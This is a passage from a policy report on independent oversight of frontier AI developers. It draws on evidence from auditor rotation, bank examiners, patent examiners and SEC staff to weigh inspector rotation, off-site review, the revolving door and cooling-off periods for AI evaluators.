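Studies of financial auditors have measured both the new findings and the loss of knowledge that result from rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews the work must both hand over after five years, but the audit firm can stay.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied how often audits in China led to audit adjustments, which are corrections to a company's draft accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect when someone new examines the accounts, and also in the departing partner's last year. The latter suggests that partners become more careful when a successor is about to see their work.

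Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found much less benefit in data from the American audit regulator. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and they found little sign that it improved after a compulsory change. Audits took more hours early in a partner's tenure, probably in part because the partner was still getting to know the client. They also found signs that audit firms work to prevent disruption around planned handovers. Unplanned changes of partner were more disruptive.

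The two results may differ because the countries differ, or because adjustments and other measures of audit quality capture different things. Neither result shows that rotation reliably greatly improves an audit. The American evidence suggests that an organisation can limit the damage from lost knowledge if it knows well in advance when the rotation will happen.

### Banks with alternating examiners

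The New York Fed moves individual examiners after three to five years at a bank. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state regulators have taken turns examining many state-chartered US banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The schedule is fixed, so a bank cannot arrange to have the gentler agency in a bad year.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also appeared to adjust their accounts as a federal examination approached.

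States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had higher rates of bank failure. Concern for the local economy explained much of the leniency, and a shortage of money and skilled staff explained some of it. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says more cautiously in its abstract that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the paper's four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system.

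This study shows that overseers with different incentives can reach different conclusions about the same company under the same rules. It cannot show whether a new examiner is tougher than one who has been at a bank for years, because the two agencies differ in much more than familiarity. It also suggests that taking turns can weaken oversight. Banks had faced both agencies in every cycle before the alternating schedule began. Alternating saved duplicated work but left the more lenient agency in sole charge half the time, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient after the change.

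### What rotation would cost at an AI developer

Inspectors on shorter rotations spend a larger share of their time learning a developer's systems. If they need six months to learn them, that is a sixth of a three-year stay but half of a one-year stay.

AI developers change their systems so quickly that even an inspector who never leaves has to keep learning. Suppose that keeping up takes a quarter of an inspector's time after the first six months. With d for that quarter, the total share of time spent learning becomes

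L/T + d(1 − L/T).

| Length of stay | Share of time spent learning, stable systems | Share of time spent learning, fast-changing systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 63% |
| 3 years | 17% | 38% |
| 5 years | 10% | 33% |
| 10 years | 5% | 29% |
| No limit | close to 0% | about 25% |

Fast-changing systems take every inspector more time to inspect, but they slightly weaken the case against rotation, because the knowledge a long-serving inspector would take away is already going out of date. Compared with no limit, a three-year limit takes away 17 percentage points of inspection time when systems are stable and about 13 when they change quickly. Extending a stay from one year to three saves far more time than extending it from three to ten.

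The six-month figure is a guess, and the calculation is too pessimistic because it treats learning time as wasted. METR's evaluator at Anthropic found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring within three weeks, and so did the pair who examined OpenAI's. Newcomers are useful partly because they ask naive questions. But finding a flaw in one system is easier than judging whether a company has become more careless since last year, and an inspector needs to have been there last year to judge that well.

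The time inspectors spend learning matters more when qualified people are scarce. If a government had 12 inspectors, learning would take up the equivalent of two of them at any time on three-year stays, and six on one-year stays. Charnock and colleagues note that rotation works only if evaluators have enough staff, and none of the three embedded exercises in the spring and summer of 2026 had more than three people.

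Inspectors could rotate even among a small number of developers. An inspector who spent three years at each of three leading labs would return to the first after six years away, which is longer than the NRC requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an inspector could switch between them without moving house, and the NRC's main reason for relaxing its limit would hardly apply.

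A more serious difficulty is that these companies are direct rivals. An inspector who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic knows about OpenAI's unreleased models and research plans, and will remember them even if bound to secrecy. Developers would therefore have reason to resist rotation, particularly while access is voluntary. They might accept it with a gap of a few months between postings, during which the inspector could review other people's work at headquarters.

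Rotation has hardly been an issue so far, because the longest fixed assessment among the 2026 agreements is Apollo's, at four months. It will become an issue if Amodei's promise of permanent access leads to multi-year postings, or if governments appoint resident inspectors. Each inspector's rotation date should then be set in advance, because a developer that can influence the timing could use rotation to remove an inspector who has become too well informed.

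### A second reviewer who never visits

An organisation can have someone else check an inspector's conclusions instead of rotating the inspector. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because developers change so fast, but they accept that long-term proximity may threaten an evaluator's independence. They suggest that staff from the evaluator's organisation who are not embedded with the developer should periodically review the findings. They also discuss rotation, but point out that it sacrifices continuity. Most evaluators in 2026 have too few people to rotate, and Charnock and colleagues treat off-site review as the alternative in that case.

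Off-site review can be cheap. Suppose an inspector looks into 200 concerns in a year and dismisses them all, wrongly in 12 cases. A reviewer who has never met the company's staff picks 40 of the 200 at random and examines them again. The chance that at least one of the wrong decisions is among them is

1 − C(188,40) / C(200,40) ≈ 0.94.

At half a day per case, the review takes 20 working days a year. Rotating inspectors every three years, with six months for each new one to learn the job, takes an average of two months a year. The review therefore takes about half as much time, and the inspector keeps all the accumulated knowledge.

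The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision from the file. If the inspector wrote the file, it may contain only the engineer's reassuring explanation, so the reviewer needs the original logs as well. The reviewer will also miss any problem that the inspector didn't think worth recording. A partial remedy is to let the reviewer search a randomly chosen week of the developer's records for concerns before seeing the inspector's findings.

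A colleague from the same organisation can correct for an inspector's friendships at the developer, but shares the organisation's interest in keeping access. A reviewer from a different organisation would be more independent. However, the developer would have to show its confidential material to a second group of people, and many developers would probably refuse unless the law required it.

### Handovers, mixed teams and offices elsewhere

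Overlapping handovers reduce the loss of knowledge when an inspector moves. The NRC lets a new resident start at a reactor site up to 12 months before the old one leaves. At nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) typically allows about three months. But the newcomer may also inherit the predecessor's outlook, including beliefs about which alerts "always turn out to be nothing". A newcomer at an AI lab could spend the first few weeks without the predecessor and write down everything that seemed odd. The two could then go through the list together, and the off-site reviewer could keep a copy.

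Mixed teams combine long-serving inspectors at a company with new arrivals. If two inspectors on three-year stays start 18 months apart, at least one of them always knows the systems. A visitor can join them for important reviews. The study of factory auditors found that experienced teams tended to report more violations and teams returning to the same factory fewer, so the most useful visitor is probably an experienced inspector who normally works at a different developer. Specialists could also examine the same practice, such as agent monitoring, at every lab in turn. They would see how other labs do it, so they would be less likely to mistake one company's bad habit for normal practice.

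Regulators can also keep inspectors assigned to the same company but move them out of its building. After 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, moved some examiners out of the banks' premises. It still does on-site work, and Charnock and colleagues cite its continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors in their own office can discuss a doubtful explanation with a colleague who has no stake in it. This arrangement conflicts with AI developers' wish to keep sensitive material on site, but inspectors could review that material there and write their conclusions elsewhere.

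### Two institutes checking each other

A government could also ask another country's institute to check its own institute's work. The British and American institutes have already tested models together, and the EU AI Office has legal powers that neither has. The findings on American banks suggest that institutes checking each other should have different interests. State examiners were more lenient partly because they cared about the local economy, and an American centre with a mandate to support American industry may be similarly lenient with OpenAI. A British institute has less reason to protect an American company's market position, although its government may want the company's investment.

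Both institutes would still depend on the same developers for access, and secrecy rules could prevent them from sharing the evidence behind a disputed finding. If they do work on the same model, the banks' experience suggests that they should test it at the same time rather than take turns. Each institute should write down its conclusions before it sees the other's, because two teams that draft a joint report from the start may settle on the milder wording without anyone noticing that they disagreed.

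## Staff moving between AI companies and their overseers

An inspector whose posting at an AI developer ends has good reason to take a job with a developer. Few other employers need the same skills as much, and developers usually pay far more than governments or non-profits. People also move the other way, because testing institutes need staff who know how companies build AI models. This movement in both directions is known as the revolving door, and it is one of 15 channels of industry influence that Wei and colleagues identify in AI policy. Its effect on oversight depends on how the hope of a company job, or loyalty to a former employer, changes the way people do their public work.

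### Leniency or expertise

According to the leniency account, which economists call the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on companies that might later employ them. This doesn't require a bargain, because an official may just not want to annoy a possible future employer.

On the expertise account, by contrast, ambitious officials have reason to investigate thoroughly, because a company that wants technical skill will look for an official who found problems that others missed. The prospect of a company job can also do harm, because officials who hope to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are complicated.

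In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain that companies encourage aggressive enforcement when they hire former officials for their expertise, but encourage leniency when they hire them for their influence over old colleagues.

The two accounts imply different patterns. If officials are seeking industry jobs, they should favor likely future employers over other companies, especially when those employers are recruiting. If they are building a reputation for skill, those who leave for industry should have been tougher than those who stayed, and more should leave when enforcement is strict.

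### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners, mostly law firms that handle applications for inventors. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not simply pick easy applications from firms they liked.

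Patent examiners who left the patent office granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. This pattern could arise even if examiners never thought about a job, because a firm might hire an examiner it had enjoyed dealing with. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore also looked at other firms the examiners might have hoped to join. Grants were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Departing examiners also favoured firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work later, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

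The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common measure of patent quality.

Like AI evaluators, patent examiners have wide discretion and deal with people in much better-paid jobs. But examiners make many small decisions, and one generous decision attracts no attention, whereas an embedded evaluator may write a single report that journalists and rival developers will read.

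### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite among trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

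SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC, and such firms have good reason to recruit strong opponents. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for this defense work rather than the 50th, damages were 28% higher, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each roughly 7% more likely.

However, lawyers who joined these specialist firms obtained weaker results on some measures if they were based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if their new firms already employed many SEC alumni. Contacts probably matter most in those settings. The study also covered only cases the SEC brought, so it would have missed a lawyer who quietly let a case drop.

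*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators, collected from a networking website. More regulators left for the private sector during periods of strict enforcement, and the number joining regulatory agencies rose by even more. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer should have left during those periods. The pattern loosely fits the expertise account, since banks under pressure need people who understand the rules, but they may hire lenient regulators as readily as strict ones. The CVs do not show how any individual treated a particular bank, and Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

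Their retention figures are more solid. About 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. Better-educated regulators left sooner. An AI institute with similar turnover would lose many of its staff soon after they had learned to do the job well.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms paid a premium for them. In the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm relied less on borrowed money. Firms with former regulators were also more likely to have a chief risk officer. They seem to have wanted help managing risk, perhaps because their regulators had demanded it.

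In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a financial firm hired a former regulator. But their data cover only public enforcement actions. Much of bank supervision is confidential, so a milder private warning would not appear in the data.

### How both accounts can be true

These studies compare different things, so their findings could both be right. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treats different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues compare lawyers who left with lawyers who didn't. Suppose an examiner grants 50% of most firms' applications but 58% of those from a future employer, while a colleague who never leaves grants 60% of everyone's. The departing examiner is tougher than the colleague even on the future employer, but still grants that employer's applications 16% more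 often than other firms'.

Something similar happens at credit-rating agencies. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes research by Elisabeth Kempf on analysts at Moody's. Investment banks were generally more likely to hire accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

The SEC study may be less relevant to AI than it seems, because the lawyers were antagonising defendants, not the law firms that later employed them. In frontier AI, the company under examination is often also a likely employer, so an evaluator's position is closer to a patent examiner's.

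A published report of a well-hidden flaw advertises the evaluator's skill to every lab, but only the developer being evaluated sees a concession in a confidential draft. An evaluator who wanted a job could therefore impress labs with published findings while accommodating the developer in private. An outsider who read only the published reports would see evidence for the expertise account.

### What people bring from their last job

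A former official can help a company by knowing people at their old agency. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that when the SEC sent companies written comments on their filings, the odds that a company amended its filing were about 32% lower if it used former SEC lawyers than if it used other lawyers. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the result. This could reflect friendships with former colleagues, but recent leavers also know best which arguments the SEC currently accepts.

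Emery and Faccio studied the careers of 420,153 people in senior posts at 12,869 firms. After a firm appointed someone who had left a government agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Appointing people who had left longer ago brought no such increase. Firms may recruit from an agency because they already plan to bid for its contracts, so the appointment may not have caused the whole increase. The firms also became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, at extra cost to the government. AI developers want government contracts too, so a former official could be useful to them well beyond safety testing.

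Neither account of the revolving door covers people who arrive from industry in much detail. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) covers more than 250 SEC accountants and 19,000 of their reviews. Most of the accountants had previously worked for one of the four largest audit firms. The study focused on financial statements that companies later had to correct, because these certainly contained an error for the SEC to find.

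McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that SEC review teams flagged errors 32% of the time when nobody on the team had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16% to 19% of the time when somebody had. The 2024 working paper put the reduction at about 30%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC. The accountants reviewed their former employers' clients, whereas a former AI lab employee inspecting that lab would have a closer tie.

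Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious, which would make it a case of shared outlook. But some of the accountants may have hoped to return to their old firms. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, but the study had only 195 observations.

### Moves in AI

Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped build both the British and American institutes. Several public officials have since gone to work for developers.

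| Person | Public role | Role at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the American institute from 2024 | Earlier led a safety team at OpenAI; joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of the UK institute, then its vice-chair | Earlier worked on governance at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Senior scientist at the UK institute | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
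| Collin Burns | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026, then replaced | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser to the UK prime minister; chair of the research funder ARIA | Joined Anthropic in September 2026 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | Joined OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Tino Cuéllar | Co-leader of California's working group on frontier AI | Became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026, then joined the company |

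Christiano has moved in both directions between AI companies and their overseers. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can take disputes about access. He may therefore help decide what Transluce, a private evaluator, gets to see, and his experience of government testing could make the committee better at judging such disputes.

Burns never took up the post at CAISI. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), during his onboarding the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, so it is unclear whether Burns's past employers were a factor.

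Clifford's move caused the most public argument. He wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and at Anthropic he took charge of relations with governments outside North America. He had planned to remain chair of ARIA, which spends public money on high-risk research (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Officials had agreed, on condition that he withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in the arrangement. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford decided to step down as ARIA's chair four days after his Anthropic job became public.

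ARIA funds research and does not inspect AI companies, so Clifford was not an overseer in the sense that Christiano was. Nor were several other prominent recruits. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK institute, advises Anthropic. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, became a director of Anthropic. Financial News (2026) lists both, along with Ball. Anthropic recruited Cuéllar after he helped lead the Californian group whose recommendations informed SB 53.

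Private evaluators also hire from developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and one of METR's recent recruits came from Anthropic. Much less is publicly known about moves between developers and the EU AI Office.

These biographies show that people move, but not how anyone did a public job. They also over-represent people well known enough to make the news. The SEC study of accountants found its effect among staff who did routine reviews, and their equivalents at an AI institute seldom appear in announcements. Even official notices about senior people can be incomplete. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions a new part-time fellowship at Stanford but not her earlier work at OpenAI. Institutes could easily publish the employment history of everyone who leads an evaluation.

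### The pay gap

Patent examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, and a patent attorney in private practice can start at $160,000. The gap in AI is much wider. The UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, and the general US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Leading developers have advertised US research posts with base salaries above $300,000.

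At AI companies, shares can be worth several times an employee's salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Some very large packages raise that average, and employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it. Even so, many evaluators could multiply their income by moving to an AI company.

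Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year in a public job, and a developer would pay $1 million a year in salary and shares. The difference over four years is $3.2 million, so a five-percentage-point increase in the evaluator's chance of getting the developer job is worth $160,000, or almost ten months of public pay. Going easy on the developer might raise that chance, but so might finding a flaw that its own engineers had missed. The pay gap strengthens either incentive, and the developer's hiring habits determine which one the evaluator has.

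Wei and colleagues suggest investing in regulators' salaries, working conditions and professional development. Paying each of 50 evaluators an extra $100,000 a year would cost $5 million, half of what the American institute had for 2024 and 2025 combined. That raise would close only an eighth of the gap in the example above, so governments will have to rely mainly on people who want to do public work and will accept less money. Better pay would still help those who want to stay but have a mortgage in San Francisco or London.

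Shares also complicate a move into government. A researcher who leaves a developer may forfeit shares the company promised but has not yet handed over, which deters many people. One who keeps shares after leaving will still gain if the company does well, so ethics rules cover investments as well as jobs.

### Why overseers hire from developers

Only a few companies train frontier models, so an institute that refused to hire their former staff would employ almost nobody who had trained one. Toynbee, whose study found the bias among SEC accountants, still sees "a key advantage" in recruiting from industry, because such people know where the serious problems are likely to be. Wei and colleagues likewise consider some industry participation desirable when it gives regulators technical expertise. Araujo and colleagues call the first institutes' relationship with industry productively close, but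 add that it might affect impartiality.

This is a strong argument for hiring from developers, but a weaker one for having those hires inspect their former lab. Their detailed knowledge of the lab's monitoring may be out of date within a year, while the bias among SEC accountants lasted several years. A former employee could instead explain the lab's systems to the colleagues who will inspect it. General skills, such as knowing how training runs go wrong, stay useful longer and apply at any developer.

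Moves from overseers to AI developers can also have benefits. If developers resemble the financial firms in Shive and Forster's study, a lab that hires an experienced evaluator may manage its risks better. However, a former evaluator also knows which tests the institute runs and how it scores them. A developer could use this knowledge to pass the tests without making its models safer.

### Testing the two accounts in AI

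A study like the one on patent examiners would need data on who examined which developer, what they found and where they worked next. Institutes and evaluation organisations mostly publish under the organisation's name, which hides individual judgements. They could keep a confidential record of this data and let independent researchers analyse it. If evaluators were lenient in the hope of a job, they would report fewer problems at the developer that later hired them than at other developers. If they were building a reputation, those who left for industry would have found more problems at all developers than their colleagues did.

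The researchers would also have to know what the evaluators had missed. The SEC study could rely on errors that companies later corrected. For AI, the closest equivalent is a flaw that was present during an assessment but discovered afterward.

Only three embedded exercises took place in the spring and summer of 2026, so it would take a long time to collect enough cases to measure how ties to a developer affect the detection of flaws. Suppose ties cut the detection rate from 32% to 17%, about as much as at the SEC. Researchers would need about 250 assessments of flawed systems, half by people with ties and half by people without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

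An experiment could produce results sooner. An institute could take old monitoring records with known flaws, change the developer's name at random, and ask evaluators to review them. If evaluators flagged fewer problems when the records carried a former employer's name, that would be good evidence of bias. Twenty evaluators reading 13 sets of records each would provide 260 readings, although readings by the same person are not independent. The experiment would be better at detecting loyalty to an old employer than leniency in the hope of a new job, because no developer would learn how an evaluator had answered.

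## Cooling-off periods and rules on financial interests

Governments restricted the revolving door in banking and auditing without waiting for studies to measure it, and they could do the same for AI. The usual tool is a cooling-off period, during which people who leave an oversight job may not work for a company they oversaw. Similar rules can stop new recruits from working on cases that involve their former employers. Other rules cover the shares overseers own and any discussions they have about future jobs while still in post.

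### The one-year bar on bank examiners

In 2002 the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at the bank. A Senate investigation later reported that the examiner had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 with a one-year post-employment bar for senior examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), as part of a law on intelligence and terrorism. Four federal banking agencies issued joint rules to apply the bar, published in the Federal Register as *One Year Post Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

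The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) bars some Federal Reserve examiners from taking pay from a bank they examined, or from a company that controls it, for a year after they leave the Fed. The bar covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant. It applies only to examiners who had "continuing, broad and lead responsibility" for the bank, and only if work on that bank was a substantial part of their job and involved routine contact with its staff. They must also have held that role for at least two of their last twelve months at the Fed.

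Someone who breaks the rule faces an order removing them from the bank and banning them from all insured banks for up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Fed's chair can waive the rule by certifying in writing that the waiver would not affect the integrity of supervision.

An examiner can join a rival bank the day after resigning, and one who hands responsibility for a bank to a colleague eleven months before resigning can join that same bank. The bar would probably not cover specialists such as Carmen Segarra, who was part of the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs but did not lead it. If the same rule applied to the 2026 assessments at OpenAI, the two-month minimum would exempt everyone on Transluce's six-week pilot, but the rule could cover the leader of Apollo's four-month team. The fine alone would do little to deter someone moving to an AI lab for several times their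 salary. A five-year ban from the industry would deter them, but no AI regulator can impose one.

### Rules that bind government staff

The staff of AI testing institutes are subject to more general rules. The table compares these with the rules for bank examiners and company auditors.

| Rule | Who is covered | Restriction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k) | Lead examiners of a bank | No paid work for that bank for one year | Industry ban of up to five years, fine of up to $250,000, or both |
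| US auditors, 15 U.S.C. 78j-1(l) | Audit firms whose former staff become a client's chief executive or a top finance officer | The firm may not audit the client if that person worked on its audit in the year before the new audit began | The firm loses the audit |
| US federal employees, 18 U.S.C. 207 | All staff, with extra limits on senior staff | Permanent ban on representing others to the government over specific matters they handled; senior staff may not lobby their old agency for a year | Fines and up to one year in prison, or five if the breach is wilful |
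| UK civil servants, Business Appointment Rules | Senior staff, and junior staff whose work creates a possible conflict | Permission needed; the government can impose a wait or other conditions for up to two years | No statutory fine |
| EU officials, Article 16 of the Staff Regulations | Officials, for two years after leaving | They must declare a new job, which the institution can forbid or limit if it relates to their last three years' work and conflicts with the institution's interests | Disciplinary action |

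CAISI's staff are federal employees. An evaluator there could join a developer immediately after resigning, but could not then represent the developer to the government over a test they had worked on. Federal law is stricter before they leave, when 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. An evaluator in job talks with a developer must therefore step aside from its case unless the agency grants a waiver.

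The UK institute is part of the government, so the Business Appointment Rules bind its civil servants. Junior staff normally need permission if they have had official dealings with the new employer, which would include many of the people who test a lab's models. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the Staff Regulations bind its officials. Both sets of rules could stop an evaluator from joining a lab for a while, but only if someone decides to apply a restriction, whereas the American bar on bank examiners applies automatically.

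The audit rule penalises the audit firm for a former employee's move, which gives the firm a reason to care where its people go. A similar rule might backfire in AI. If METR had to stop evaluating OpenAI for a year whenever OpenAI recruited a METR evaluator into a senior post, OpenAI could get rid of METR by making a generous job offer. METR would also be harder to replace than an auditor, because few organisations can do its work, whereas a company that loses its auditor can find another large firm.

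### What embedded evaluators have agreed to

Embedded evaluators are not government staff, so their restrictions come mainly from contracts and their own organisations' policies. OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's summary of its own terms does not mention a cooling-off period, but under those terms OpenAI must approve in advance anyone Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

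This puts a company in charge of policing conflicts of interest, some of which benefit it. OpenAI has a strong reason to reject an evaluator with close ties to Anthropic, but much less reason to reject one who hopes to work at OpenAI. Transluce would need to check for the second kind of conflict itself, or ask someone with no stake in the result to do it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the company it is evaluating, meaning that they keep their job but take no part in that evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Neither policy clearly covers an evaluator who owns no shares in the company but hopes for a job there that includes substantial equity.

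METR and Transluce both use AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer no after leaving the developer last month, or while considering a job offer from it.

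Bak-Coleman's clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer was still no. METR seems to have been open about this, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. But disclosure does not help readers much when they cannot check the work, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. A CAISSI employee in the same position would almost certainly have had to step aside.

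Past jobs are another gap. According to Bak-Coleman, a former OpenAI employee who had joined METR was credited on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not show the earlier job. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about current job discussions without making its 19 pages noticeably longer.

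### Protecting secrets or protecting independence

Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, along with vetting and supervision, to protect the developer's intellectual property rather than to prevent leniency. A waiting period lets some of what an evaluator has learned go out of date before a rival can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes cooling-off periods to keep auditors independent. They would apply to people who move from industry into auditing and to those who move back, together with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

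To protect OpenAI's secrets, a contract has to bar its evaluators from working for rival labs, but to protect the evaluators' independence, it has to bar them from working for OpenAI. A contract with only the first bar could make capture more likely, because OpenAI would become the one leading lab that could hire the evaluators immediately. The effect of a cooling-off period on capture therefore depends on which employers it names.

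Private cooling-off agreements may be hard to enforce. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a job. A statutory ban would avoid that problem.

### How much a bar takes away

Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $700,000 at the lab they are assessing. They expect such jobs to last only five more years, perhaps because AI will do the work by then. Moving immediately would earn them an extra $2.5 million over that time. A one-year cooling-off period would reduce this gain by a fifth if they earned their old salary elsewhere during that year.

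| Bar | Income during the bar | Extra money over five years | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $2.5 million | 0% |
| One year | $200,000 | $2.0 million | 20% |
| One year | Nothing | $1.8 million | 28% |
| Two years | $200,000 a year | $1.5 million | 40% |
| Two years | Nothing | $1.1 million | 56% |

Paying evaluators their old salary during a cooling-off period makes the restriction fairer and less off-putting to recruits, but it also weakens the deterrent against leaving for a developer. If seven of an institute's 50 evaluators left for developers each year, giving each a year's paid leave would cost $1.4 million annually.

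None of these bars removes the temptation to please the lab. If going easy on the lab raised an evaluator's chance of a job offer by five percentage points, that increase would be worth $125,000 without a bar, $100,000 with a one-year bar and $75,000 with a two-year bar on paid leave. If the job would last five years whenever it began, the bar would only delay the money, and the evaluator would lose even less.

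If the lab pays in shares that rise in value, the evaluator's loss from the bar can be larger or smaller, depending on when the lab fixes the number of shares. Suppose the lab pays the extra $500,000 a year in shares, sets their number at the price on the day the evaluator joins, and delivers them at the end of each year. If the price rises 30% a year, five years of shares are worth about $5.9 million. After a one-year bar, the evaluator joins at a higher price, gets fewer shares, and receives about $4.0 million over the remaining four years, almost a third less. But if the lab promises the shares at today's price before the bar begins, the evaluator loses only the first year's shares, or 11%. The lab could also pay a large signing bonus when the bar ends. An effective rule would have to cover promises made during the waiting period as well as pay.

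### Effects on conduct and recruitment

Some evidence suggests that such restrictions influence who takes public jobs. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared utility regulators in American states with and without these laws. Commissioners in states with the laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward, but they also had less expertise on average and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, so the laws did not necessarily cause all of these differences.

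*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studies the one-year federal lobbying restriction, which applies only to employees whose pay reaches a certain level. Salaries bunched just below that level, especially in agencies with broad regulatory powers that deal with high-paying industries. Some officials apparently gave up pay rises to avoid the restriction, even though it would not have stopped them from taking an industry job. Since even this mild rule changed behaviour, an outright bar on working for a lab would probably put off some good candidates.

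This evidence is much weaker on whether inspectors under a bar write tougher reports, which nobody has tested in AI. The worked example suggests that a one-year bar would have a modest effect on anyone who cares mainly about money. The bar may do more to stop companies from buying influence. Emery and Faccio found that recent leavers, but not earlier ones, were associated with more government contracts, which suggests that a former official's contacts lose value within a couple of years.

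### Former employers and shares on entry

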